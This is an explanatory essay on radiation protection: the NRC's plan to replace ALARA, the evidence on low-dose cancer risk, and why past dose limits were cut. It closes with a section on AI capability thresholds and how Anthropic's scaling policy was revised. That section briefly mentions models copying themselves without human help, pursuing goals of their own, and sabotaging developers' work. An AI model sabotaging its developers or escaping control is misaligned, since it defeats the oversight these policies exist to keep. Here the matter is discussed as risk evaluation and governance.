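The proposal keeps the linear model and the yearly limits of 50 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public. The NRC largely rejected the order's scientific premise. It looked for a dose below which radiation causes no cancer and found no scientific consensus that one exists. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold could be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what a worker may receive in a year.

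ALARA would disappear from the regulations, and a "graded approach to dose management" would replace it. Employers would have to take specific steps once a worker's expected dose passed certain levels:

| Expected dose in a year | Required or permitted step |
|---|---|
| above 1 mSv | train the worker in radiation safety |
| above 5 mSv | monitor that worker's dose |
| above 50 mSv | use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |

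The first two duties already exist. The change would remove the general duty to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce doses further. Under the planned guidance, an employer could decline any measure that cost more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoided (a person-rem is one rem received by one person). The shield in the earlier example spares twenty workers 5 millisieverts (half a rem) each, or 10 person-rem in total, so an employer could decline it if it cost more than $52,000.

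The NRC gets the $5,200 by multiplying the value it puts on preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, the $5,200 implies about $10 million per death prevented. The calculation assumes that small doses carry a proportional risk, so the linear model would still determine how much protection a plant has to buy. This is close in principle to what the ICRP meant by ALARA in 1977, but the NRC reports that many plants spend well above its figure.

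The statement that the limits aren't changing needs some qualification. A new procedure, the "planned occupational dose limit extension", would let a worker receive up to 100 millisieverts in a year by drawing on unused allowance from that year and the previous four. A worker who had received 10 millisieverts in each of those four years would have 210 millisieverts left of the five-year total of 250, and could receive 100 of them this year. A dose of 100 millisieverts carries about a 1 in 250 risk of fatal cancer, by the ICRP's 1990 estimate. The 1958 formula also let workers use saved-up allowance.

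American rules have permitted a doubled dose since 1991, but only in exceptional circumstances, with a lifetime cap and a check of the worker's whole exposure history. No employer has reported using that option, and the NRC attributes this partly to the paperwork. The new procedure would be easier to use, but it would exclude minors and women who have declared a pregnancy. It also would not apply to the lens of the eye, because the NRC considers the risk to the lens too uncertain.

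The ceiling on the public's dose from a plant's airborne emissions would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts a year. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, gives the example of radioactive wastewater. Plants now aim to keep the dose from it at 0.03 millisieverts or less, but would have to act only at 0.25. Plants could also apply for permission to expose people to more than 1 millisievert a year, and the present cap of 5 on such exceptions would end. People caring for hospital patients who have had radioactive treatment could receive 20 millisieverts without the hospital needing a special exemption, as it does now.

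The added risk to any one neighbour of a plant would be small. By the NRC's arithmetic, 0.25 millisieverts a year for seventy years adds about 0.09 percentage points to a 20% lifetime risk of dying of cancer, compared with 0.04 points at the present ceiling. Most plants already expose their neighbours to much less radiation than either level.

### The case against a straight line

The most common biological objection to LNT is that cells repair themselves. One gray of X-rays breaks both strands of the DNA in each cell at roughly forty places, and the cell mends most of the breaks. If repair keeps up with damage at low doses, a dose of a few millisieverts may do no harm. Some scientists go further and argue for hormesis, the idea that a little radiation is beneficial because it stimulates the body's defences. In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to adopt this view, double the limit for workers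 and give the public the same limit. The NRC refused in 2021, citing the lack of compelling evidence.

The usual reply is that, at very low doses, lowering the dose further reduces the number of damaged cells but does not make the repair in each one any easier. At about 1 milligray of gamma rays, about one electron track crosses each cell nucleus on average. At a tenth of that dose, most nuclei are not hit, and the few that are hit suffer the same damage as before. NRC staff made a similar point in 2012, saying that a threshold would require either perfect repair or a single track that could do no harm. This is a good argument against a threshold in the first step towards cancer, but it is weaker for later steps, because the body may remove damaged cells more effectively when there are fewer of them.

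Critics also point out that a dose spread over years does less harm than the same dose received all at once. Russell's experiments on mice found this for mutations, and the ICRP allows for it at low doses by halving the risk per unit of dose that it estimates from high doses. This makes the line relating risk to dose less steep, but it doesn't create a threshold below which there is no risk.

People who live with high natural radiation provide a more direct test. In coastal Kerala, in southern India, thorium in the sand exposes some residents to several times the usual background. In a 2009 paper, Nair and colleagues followed about 70,000 residents for an average of ten years. They recorded 1,379 cancers and found no increase in cancer risk with dose. Their best estimate was that risk fell by 13% per gray, with a 95% confidence interval from a 58% fall to a 46% rise. The result is evidence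 against a large risk from slow exposure, but it does not exclude a modest one. The researchers also had to estimate lifetime doses from measurements in and around people's homes.

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, criticizes how the model came to be accepted. He argues that Muller had seen the Rochester group's slow-dose result, which suggested a threshold, a few weeks before he ruled one out in his Nobel lecture. He also accuses the Academy's geneticists of concealing in 1956 how widely their estimates of genetic damage differed. The physicist Jan Beyea, among others, disputes his reading of the documents.

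Calabrese has a point about Muller's overconfidence, but Muller also had reason to be cautious about one surprising result, and he wanted someone to repeat the work. More importantly, even if Calabrese were right about all of the history, that would not tell us much about cancer. The ICRP relied on leukaemia data as well as fly data when it adopted the linear assumption in 1966, and the model's defenders now rely mainly on studies of people.

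Another objection is that acting on LNT can do harm even if LNT is right. Kathryn Higley, president of the NCRP, described to McDermott a worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a little airborne radioactivity. The worker moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could be more harmful than the dose avoided. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japanese authorities attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, many of them of old people, to the evacuation and its aftermath. Those deaths are a strong reason to weigh the harms of protection, but they are not evidence that the radiation was harmless.

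### The studies of workers and children

INWORKS, the largest multinational study of cancer in nuclear workers, covers 309,932 people in France, Britain and the United States who wore dose badges. Richardson and colleagues published its latest results on solid cancers in the *BMJ* in 2023. They followed the workers for almost 35 years on average and counted 28,089 deaths from solid cancers. The rate of these deaths rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%).

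Few workers received close to a gray, and the average was about 18 milligray over a career. When the researchers included only total doses under 100 milligray, the slope roughly doubled, to 112% per gray (45% to 180%). Below 20 milligray, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pappas gives the low-dose range in such studies as under 100 millirem, which is a hundred times too low.

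INWORKS is strong evidence because its subjects were adults who received small doses slowly, as today's workers do. Their risk per unit of dose was not clearly lower than that of atomic-bomb survivors exposed as adults, as it should have been if spreading out a dose halved its effect. The study's main weakness is the lack of records of who smoked, but excluding lung cancer changed the result only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain all of it. The early badges were also inaccurate, but the risk per unit of dose was higher among workers hired later, whose doses are more reliable.

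The American Million Person Study, which re-examined the radium dial workers, is less supportive so far. Boice and colleagues reported in 2022 on 135,193 nuclear power plant workers from one of its largest groups. Deaths from solid cancers hardly rose with dose, but leukaemia deaths rose by 15% per 100 milligray (90% confidence interval 0.1% to 31%).

Studies of children who have had CT scans suggest the opposite. The European EPI-CT project followed almost a million people scanned before age 22 and found that blood cancers rose steeply with dose. It found a similar pattern for brain cancer in a group of about 660,000. In 2025 Smith-Bindman and colleagues reported that blood cancers rose even more steeply with dose among 3.7 million children in the United States and Canada.

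| Group | Cancers | Change in risk per 100 milligray | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| INWORKS, all doses | solid cancer deaths | +5% | +3% to +8% (90%) |
| US nuclear power workers | solid cancer deaths | +1% | −3% to +5% (95%) |
| Kerala residents | all except leukaemia | −1% | −6% to +5% (95%) |
| EPI-CT | blood cancers | +196% | +110% to +312% (95%) |
| EPI-CT | brain cancer | +127% | +51% to +269% (95%) |
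| US and Canadian children | blood cancers | +254% | +170% to +351% (95%) |

An increase of 3% or 4% per 100 milligray would fit all of the first three rows, even though they look contradictory. The children's figures are much higher partly because children are more sensitive to radiation and partly because these cancers are rare in the young, so a few extra cases produce a large percentage increase. The EPI-CT researchers estimated that a typical scan today would cause one or two blood cancers per 10,000 children over the following twelve years.

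A serious difficulty with the CT studies is that an early, undiagnosed tumour can cause the symptoms that lead doctors to scan a child, and some inherited conditions lead to both scans and cancer. The researchers tried to correct for this by excluding blood cancers that appeared within two years of the first scan and brain cancers that appeared within five. This removes much of the problem, but probably not all of it, especially for slow-growing brain tumours.

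The data on atomic-bomb survivors have also become harder to summarise. In 2017 Grant and colleagues found that the rate of solid cancers rose in a straight line with dose among women but in an upward curve among men, which would mean a smaller risk for men at low doses. In 2018 the NCRP reviewed 29 studies of various exposed groups and judged that 20 supported the linear model at least somewhat, but only five of those did so strongly. Five others gave no support, and four were inconclusive. On balance the evidence favours some risk below 100 milligray, but it is too weak to establish how risk changes with dose below about 20 milligray.

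### Why larger studies have not settled it

Low-dose studies have to find a few extra cancers among a great many ordinary ones. Suppose that 20% of people die of cancer anyway, and that each gray adds 5 percentage points. In a group of N people who each receive D gray, the extra deaths number 0.05 × D × N. The ordinary deaths vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 × N). Dividing one by the other shows how clearly the effect stands out:

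0.05 × D × N ÷ √(0.16 × N) = 0.125 × D × √N.

If the dose falls tenfold, √N has to rise tenfold to compensate, so the sample size N has to rise a hundredfold. The sample needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the dose.

| Dose (gray) | People | Ordinary cancer deaths | Chance variation | Extra deaths | Extra ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 13 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 126 | 500 | 4 |
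| 0.01 | 10 million | 2 million | 1,265 | 5,000 | 4 |

This assumes researchers know the ordinary death rate exactly. If they had to measure it in an unexposed group of the same size, the ratio would fall from about 4 to 2.8.

A country with national health records might be able to study ten million people, but bias is a worse problem because it does not shrink as a study grows. In the bottom row, radiation raises cancer deaths by only 0.25%. Smoking causes perhaps 30% of cancer deaths in the United States, so if 20.2% of the exposed group smoked and only 20% of the comparison group did, smoking alone would add about 0.3%, or 6,000 deaths. The study would find a highly significant increase in cancer deaths even though smoking could account for all of it.

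Researchers can partly get around this by comparing people with different doses within the same workforce, as INWORKS does. But most of the information then comes from the minority with the highest doses, and without them the study would not have shown a clear trend. At the average INWORKS dose, the study's slope implies roughly 260 extra deaths in a total of 28,089, compared with a chance variation of about 170.

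Those who believe in a threshold face the same statistical problem. As in the dispute over radium, studies that find no extra cancers at 10 milligray usually had little chance of detecting any. Better biology might eventually help more than studying larger groups, for instance if researchers found a mark that radiation leaves in the tumours it causes.

### Supporters and critics of the proposal

In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, the Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that ALARA amounts to an open-ended expectation of ever lower doses, and that a company designing a new reactor should know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. Many specialists outside the agency agree that ALARA has drifted from its purpose. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that in practice people "just drove doses as low as possible". Zhang reports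 that the American Nuclear Society has made the same complaint.

It is less clear that this required abolishing the rule. In 2021 the NRC answered similar complaints by explaining that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers this description correct but doubts that another clarification would change how inspectors and plants behave. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the agency to define "reasonable" and keep the principle. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists also wants to improve ALARA, and points out that it already allows trade-offs.

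The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates them at $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The NRC did not quantify every benefit, and clearer rules could matter more to a small company designing its first reactor. Still, if ALARA were one of the main obstacles to nuclear power, removing it should save far more.

The main safety question is whether doses would rise. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that plants would keep reducing them. Plants have a financial reason to, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, is less confident that doses to the public would stay low without pressure from the regulator. True is probably right about large existing plants, which have built up equipment and habits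 over decades, but the new companies the proposal is meant to help have neither.

Workers have more at stake than the public. David Richardson, who led the INWORKS analysis, told Pappas that 50 millisieverts a year over a career would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. That is about twice the 9.4% risk of fatal cancer implied by the ICRP's 1990 estimate, probably because he includes cancers that people survive and does not halve the risk for slow exposure. Both figures are far above the 1 death in 1,000 workers that the American workplace-safety agency treats as significant. Hardly anyone receives such doses now, but that is largely because of ALARA.

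The most serious weakness in the proposal is that the NRC justified keeping its limit at 50 millisieverts partly by the low doses workers received, and now proposes to drop ALARA, the principle that helped keep those doses low. Higley, who likes some parts of the proposal, told McDermott that the United States may need to adopt the international limit of 20 millisieverts if it drops ALARA. That limit would also suit the NRC's stated aim of replacing judgement with a clear number.

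The ICRP has been reviewing its whole system since 2021 and expects to need years to produce new general recommendations. It is considering, among other things, whether to keep halving the estimated risk for slow exposures, a practice that the INWORKS results have made harder to justify. Until then, its 2007 recommendations, including ALARA, remain in force. On the present timetable, the NRC will finish its rule well before the ICRP finishes its review.

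## Why each limit looked sound, and what the radiation cases have in common

Supporters of the American proposal to drop ALARA believe that radiation protection has become stricter than the evidence requires, and they may be right about some very small doses. But experts underestimated harm several times in the twentieth century, and their reasons for confidence were much the same each time. The table compares the evidence behind seven limits.

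| Limit | Harm watched for | People observed | Years of observation | Safety margin | What overturned it | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 0.2 r a day (1934) | burns and other visible injury | a small group of hospital staff | about 10 at most | 10 times below a dose with no visible injury | more penetrating radiation, worry about cancer and mutations, more workers | halved in 1950 |
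| Radium in the body, 0.1 microgram (1941) | bone disease and other symptoms | 27 | over 15 for most | 12 times below the lowest burden with injury | nothing | none |
| Shoe-fitting machines, 2 r per exposure (1946) | unclear | none known | none known | unclear | failed inspections, medical warnings, little benefit | bans instead of a lower limit |
| Workers, 0.3 r a week (1949–50) | damage to blood-forming organs | mostly laboratory animals | 2 or 3 | about 2 times below the supposed threshold | mutations in flies and mice, expected growth in the use of radiation | cut to a third in 1956–58 |
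| Workers, 50 mSv a year (as defended in 1977) | fatal cancer and inherited disorders | tens of thousands of bomb survivors, and patients | up to 30 | none at the limit, but the average dose was a tenth of it | more cancer deaths, a new projection, revised doses | cut to 20 on average in 1990 |
| Public, 5 mSv a year (1956–58) | mainly mutations | none directly | none | 10 times below the workers' average | a stricter use of existing risk estimates | cut to a fifth in 1985 |
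| Lens of the eye, 150 mSv a year | cataracts that impair sight | 173 patients, 33 of them below 2 gray | about 9 for the 33 | almost none over a full career | longer follow-up, better eye examinations | cut to 20 on average in 2011 |

A large study did not guarantee a lasting limit. The radium limit was based on only 27 people, yet it never had to be lowered. The ICRP had data on tens of thousands of people in 1977, but most of them were still alive and could develop cancer later.

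### Early harm as a substitute for all harm

Doctors recognised X-ray burns within a year of Röntgen's discovery. *Biological control in a plutonium production facility* (1980) points out that they took much longer to recognise the harm from radioactive material inside the body. Recognising burns so quickly probably encouraged them to expect that any serious injury would appear fairly soon.

Blood tests were an improvement on looking at the skin, but they had the same weakness, because a normal result did not show that a worker was safe. The American radium handbook had warned of this in 1934, yet employers in the 1950s compared workers' blood counts before and after exposure almost as widely as they used film badges.

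A worked example shows how badly a short survey can mislead. Suppose that forty workers each receive 500 millisieverts a year, roughly the 1934 limit, for ten years. Each accumulates 5 sieverts. At about 5% extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the expected number of deaths is:

40 × 5 × 0.05 = 10.

A doctor who examined the workers after five years would probably find nothing. Solid cancers typically take 25 to 40 years to appear, so the doctor could realistically hope to find only leukaemia, which takes at least two. The dose received more than two years earlier would rise from zero at the end of the second year to 150 rad at the end of the fifth, an average of 75 rad over three years. Edward Lewis's upper estimate was two leukaemia cases per million people per rad per year, which gives:

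40 × 75 × 3 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.018 cases.

So the survey has about a 2% chance of finding even one leukaemia caused by radiation. Waiting the full ten years raises the chance to about 12%.

If researchers followed the same forty people until they died, which would take about fifty years, the harm at this dose would be hard to miss. About eight would be expected to die of cancer without the radiation, and at least sixteen with it. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred times. At today's limit of 20 millisieverts a year, ten years of work would cause only 0.4 extra deaths among the forty, which is too few to detect however long researchers followed them.

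The figure of ten deaths is an illustration, not an estimate of actual deaths. The ICRP meant its 5% for low doses and a population that includes children, and a total of 5 sieverts is far outside the usual range. Its figure for adult workers, 4%, would give eight deaths. Poorly penetrating X-rays would cause fewer.

### Missing people and mistaken doses

Surveys of people at work also miss anyone who has left. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, only about 24 of the original forty remain after five years, and people who have fallen ill are more likely to have left. Mutscheller's survey of X-ray departments had this weakness. The radium researchers largely avoided it by tracing former workers.

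Errors in measuring dose made some of the evidence falsely reassuring. The twelvefold overestimate of the radium in Eben Byers's body made radium seem less deadly than it was, and the 1965 dose estimates for Hiroshima did the same for gamma rays.

Better measurements do not always lead to lower limits. Rowland's corrections to the radium doses made the 1941 limit look safer. The effect of a correction depends on whose dose was wrong and whether it was too high or too low.

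### Agreement without independence

Mutscheller and Sievert reached similar figures partly because they both treated the absence of visible injury as evidence of safety. Something similar happened among the expert bodies. Lauriston Taylor recounts the episode in a 1972 statement accompanying *Proposed Rule Making* (Taylor, 1971), his letter to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congressional hearings that began in 1957 showed that the federal government relied entirely on the NCRP and ICRP for its standards. This seemed odd, since the government controlled neither body, and it led to the creation of the Federal Radiation Council. The council consulted experts from around the country for nearly a year and then adopted almost the same limits.

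The council's agreement was some confirmation of the figures, since it could have rejected them. But the council had drawn on the NCRP's expertise and had the same studies to work from, so it would have missed any harm that those studies had missed. An outsider could still have counted it as a third body confirming the figures.

Agreement between studies is better evidence when their methods have different weaknesses. Alice Stewart's survey of mothers and MacMahon's study of medical records together provide much stronger evidence about X-rays in pregnancy than two surveys of mothers would have.

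### What a safety margin can cover

Taylor's statement describes the usual method for setting a limit on a poison. Toxicologists test smaller and smaller doses until they can no longer observe an effect, then set the limit at a fraction of that dose. Taylor considered this method generally satisfactory, though experts sometimes had to revise the resulting limits. The early X-ray and radium limits followed much the same reasoning.

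The safety margin allows for uncertainty about a known harm, for example because people differ or an instrument is inaccurate. It protects less reliably against a harm that nobody has noticed yet, because that harm may have a lower threshold or none.

The radium limit protected people against head carcinomas, a type of cancer that the 1941 committee knew almost nothing about. The committee was careful, but it was also lucky, because it had no way of knowing that the intakes that cause head carcinomas are broadly similar to those that cause bone sarcomas.

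A good limit for one substance can easily mislead people about another, as happened with plutonium. The Manhattan Project had to cut its first plutonium limit within about a year. Its scientists had based the limit on sound radium data, but they had assumed that plutonium would do the same damage in the body as radium.

### Three explanations for the cuts

A committee might lower a limit because it learns that a dose does more harm than it thought. It might instead decide to accept less risk, perhaps because many more people now work with radiation. Or it might be responding to exaggerated fear. These explanations can overlap, but only the first implies that the old limit rested on a factual mistake.

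Walker (2000) writes in *Permissible Dose* that radiation has aroused more sustained controversy and public fear than any comparable hazard. J. Samuel Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the NRC (2000) announced the book as an account of how scientific research and political controversy had both led to lower limits. Clarke (2001), in *Progress towards new recommendations from the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, says that protection standards changed with both scientific understanding and social and ethical standards. Both accounts seem right for the century as a whole, but how much science contributed differs a good deal from one cut to the next.

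The 1949–50 cut came mainly from a stricter view of acceptable risk. The American committee cited growing numbers of workers and affordable precautions, not new injuries. But the cut was also partly a correction, because the ICRP believed the old limit was close to the threshold for harm. Public fear is a less likely cause, because the major debate about fallout began several years later.

The 1956–58 cut for workers is harder to classify. The committees acted on evidence about mutations, so it looks like a correction, but they had probably overestimated the inherited damage. The cut also came during the fallout controversy, and Walker's political explanation fits it better than it fits any of the others. If mutations had been the only danger, the charge of over-caution would have some merit.

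But the committees had also greatly underestimated the risk of cancer. At the ICRP's 1990 estimate of 4% per sievert, a worker receiving 150 millisieverts a year would have had about a 1 in 170 chance of a fatal cancer from each year's work. The committees were right to cut the limit to an average of 50 millisieverts a year, though their reasoning was partly wrong. The new limit for the public was based more on the number of people exposed and the average dose to the population.

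In 1985, the ICRP cut the limit for the public fivefold, almost entirely because it decided to accept less risk. It had not raised its estimate of how dangerous radiation was.

The 1990 cut to the limit for workers was mainly a correction for a large rise in the estimated risk of fatal cancer. Cost and judgement also affected the new limit of 20 millisieverts, making it higher than the new risk estimate alone would have suggested.

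**2011.** The lens limit is the clearest correction of the five, because the ICRP changed only its estimate of the harmful dose.

The ICRP lowered the dose it permitted workers, but the calculated risk it accepted for them rose, which is evidence against the idea that it steadily became more cautious. The risk of fatal cancer from a year at the limit was about 1 in 5,000 by its 1966 estimate, 1 in 2,000 by its 1977 estimate, and 1 in 1,250 after it cut the limit in 1990. It also raised the limit for the skin over the same period.

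### The case for over-caution

Taylor made the best-informed case that protection had gone too far. In 1971 the AEC proposed a target of 5 millirem (0.05 millisieverts) a year for people living near certain nuclear plants, about a twentieth of natural background. The agency had no new evidence of harm, but experience had shown that plants could usually meet the target. In *Proposed Rule Making*, Taylor accepted that keeping doses that low was in the public interest where practical. He wanted the AEC to state prominently that it was not correcting an unsafe limit, because people might otherwise be alarmed by any higher dose.

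He was less restrained in the 1972 statement, where he blamed "unsupportable and unreasonable political and public pressures" for the proposal. He predicted that once the target became a rule, officials would treat 4.99 millirem as good and 5.01 as bad, and that someone would try to stop a vital plant over the difference. At a risk of 5% per sievert, 5 millirem gives a person about a 1 in 400,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Spending a lot to avoid part of that dose could well be a poor use of money, even if the linear model is correct.

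Taylor also mentions a cut that fits none of the three explanations. In 1971 the NCRP lowered the public's limit for individual organs to 0.5 rem a year, the figure it already used for the whole body. It had no new evidence of increased danger and made the change largely to simplify the rules, so not every reduction reflects a discovery about biology.

His argument is much weaker when he applies it to workers. The 1972 statement claims that nobody had identified any injury, "individually or statistically", among people who kept within the limits, even when those limits were six times higher. Taylor said in Jerusalem eight years later, "Today we know about all we need to know for adequate protection". By 1990 the ICRP had raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer about fourfold.

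In the same lecture Taylor dismissed theories of injury at very low levels as "figments of the imagination", because forty years of searching had not found any. But he also acknowledged that a study of a few rads a year would need millions of people. Researchers had not been able to run a study that could find the effect, which largely undermines his argument. The INWORKS study of nuclear workers has since found more cancer deaths at higher doses, including among people with career totals under 100 milligray. This is the statistical evidence Taylor had said was missing, although it is still weak for the smallest doses.

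Taylor had a better question about doses below that level, where nobody can measure the harm: "how large is half of something that cannot be measured?" The ICRP can calculate an answer by assuming that harm is proportional to dose, but nobody can check it by counting cancers. It is therefore most plausible that limits are too cautious for very small doses to the public, and least plausible that the old limits for workers were.

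### Two cases outside the pattern

The radium limit lasted for reasons that the other committees could only partly have copied. Physicists could still measure the radium in a person's bones decades after exposure, but nobody could measure a radiologist's past X-ray dose that way. A wide safety margin was also unusually effective for radium, because the risk of bone cancer fell much faster than the dose.

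Even so, the committee studied ill people as well as healthy ones and set the limit well below the lowest burden known to cause injury, and others could have done the same. It also helped that painters had already stopped pointing brushes with their lips, so the limit was never seriously tested.

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope is a different kind of exception. Critics objected that the machines did too little good to justify any exposure, and a more accurate limit would not have resolved that objection. The machines' disappearance is therefore very weak evidence about whether experts overestimate or underestimate biological harm.

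### Whether anyone could have known sooner

Several warnings preceded the first international limit. By 1903, animal experiments had shown that the skin, the blood-forming organs and the reproductive organs were the most vulnerable to radiation. In 1927, Muller reported that radiation caused mutations. In 1929, Harrison Martland described bone cancers in dial painters, which showed that radiation inside the body could kill people years later.

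The people setting X-ray limits had understandable reasons for giving these findings little weight. Muller had used large doses on flies, and the damage would appear in later generations rather than in hospital staff. The dial painters had swallowed radium, while radiologists stood near an X-ray tube. But the American committee's members came from medicine, physics and the X-ray industry. A geneticist might have asked earlier whether a tolerance dose existed, as Muller did when he joined the work in the 1940s.

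The leukaemia among radiologists was easier to find. March counted 8 cases among 175 deaths between 1929 and 1943. If the cases were spread evenly, someone reading the same death notices at the end of 1935 would have found three or four among about 82 deaths, where 0.4 would be expected. Chance would produce at least three cases less than 1% of the time. The count needed no new instrument or theory, and someone could probably have done it before the American committee published its 1936 rules, but nobody is known to have tried.

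Researchers checked Stewart's warning, and the first results conflicted. Doubt was reasonable in 1960 but less so by 1972, ten years after MacMahon's study. By then there was a good answer to the doubts about recall, and avoiding unnecessary X-rays in pregnancy had few drawbacks. Yet in his statement that year, Taylor still mentioned only "possible effects" on the foetus from about 1 rad and questioned whether the conclusions were valid.

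Interests also affected which warnings people took seriously. The company that employed the dial painters had an obvious reason to doubt that radium was harming them. Government agencies could also have conflicting interests. A 1954 law made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's priorities gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work.

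Dimitrokali and Rentetzi see Taylor's career as a mixture of scientific expertise, institutional power and politics. Their view is more realistic than Taylor's own, which was that scientists were about as free of special interests as any group because their training made them objective. But a person with a special interest can still be right. Frederick Flinn had worked for the radium company and denied the danger, yet he later sat on the committee that set the limit that lasted longest in the table. The NCRP and ICRP also cut the workers' limit in the late 1950s, while the American government was trying hard to build a nuclear industry.

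Much of the decisive evidence for the 1990 cut did not exist earlier. Researchers could not tell how the cancer risk would change as young survivors aged until more of them had grown old. The ICRP could not have calculated the right figure in 1977, but it could have been less confident about the one it had. It thought a major undiscovered hazard unlikely because researchers had followed exposed people for up to thirty years. By then, Evans's group and Argonne's had found cancers in people who had swallowed radium more than forty years before.

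## Thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities and how they have been revised, 2023 to 2026

In 1977 the ICRP could base its limit for workers on thirty years of data on cancer deaths. When AI developers began setting thresholds in 2023, no AI model had caused the kind of catastrophe they wanted to prevent, so they had to rely on forecasts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy setting such thresholds in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI.

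### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. European Union law, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can work out the number of operations fairly easily, even before training starts, but it is only an indirect guide to danger.

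A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for instance, require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this risk reliably because they have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that nobody can yet make comparably reliable estimates for AI.

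A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds a workable compromise because they are more closely tied to danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Most companies use them. The main drawback is that the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to the model and what they do with it.

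### How a company tests for a dangerous capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. Staff check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one they tested fully. It counts as such if its "effective compute" has grown fourfold or if six months of smaller improvements have accumulated. Effective compute allows for better algorithms as well as more computing.
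2. They work out who might misuse the model, how, and which missing skill currently stops those people.
3. They test a version without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. They also give it the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might use. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation.
4. They forecast informally how much better the model might do by the next round of tests.
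5. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the evidence shows that the model is far enough below the threshold.

If the evidence did not show this, Anthropic promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. For the weapons threshold, it would then have to apply safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These make it hard for users to get dangerous help from the model and for criminals or other non-state attackers to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected the security work alone to require 5 to 10% of its employees. If it could not protect a model adequately, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable.

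### The sixfold buffer and the changes of 2024

Under the 2023 version, Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also had to design the tests to give a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. With this safety buffer, even if the company then scaled the model up fourfold before testing again, the dangerous level would still be 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) the model's effective compute.

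In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. The company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's techniques could not predict a buffer with any confidence. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead, and thought the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly. That may have been true, but the buffer was meant to protect against errors in such predictions.

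Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal forecasts and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and argued that rushed testing gave worse results. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. The longer interval loosened the policy, although the fourfold trigger remained, so unusually fast growth would still prompt testing.

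Other changes in version 2.0 were mixed. Anthropic had planned to apply stronger safeguards to any model that could copy itself and survive without human help, but it now decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, required only more tests. It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Finally, it replaced fixed tests with a requirement that its staff argue that a model was well below each threshold. Fixed tests can miss new dangers, but outsiders can check more easily whether a company has run a test than whether it has made a good argument.

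Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional well before the company dropped it. In 2023 the policy's escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

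In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not shown that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The decision applied the existing rule without revising it, and is the best example of the policy working as intended.

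Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had loosened the security standard it would soon have to meet. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Until then the company had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from many users reaching an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. This is reasonable, but the timing suggests that cost or difficulty also played a part.

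### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If it had treated the threshold as crossed, it would have had to publish a full case for how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. It did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, and this covered some of the same issues.

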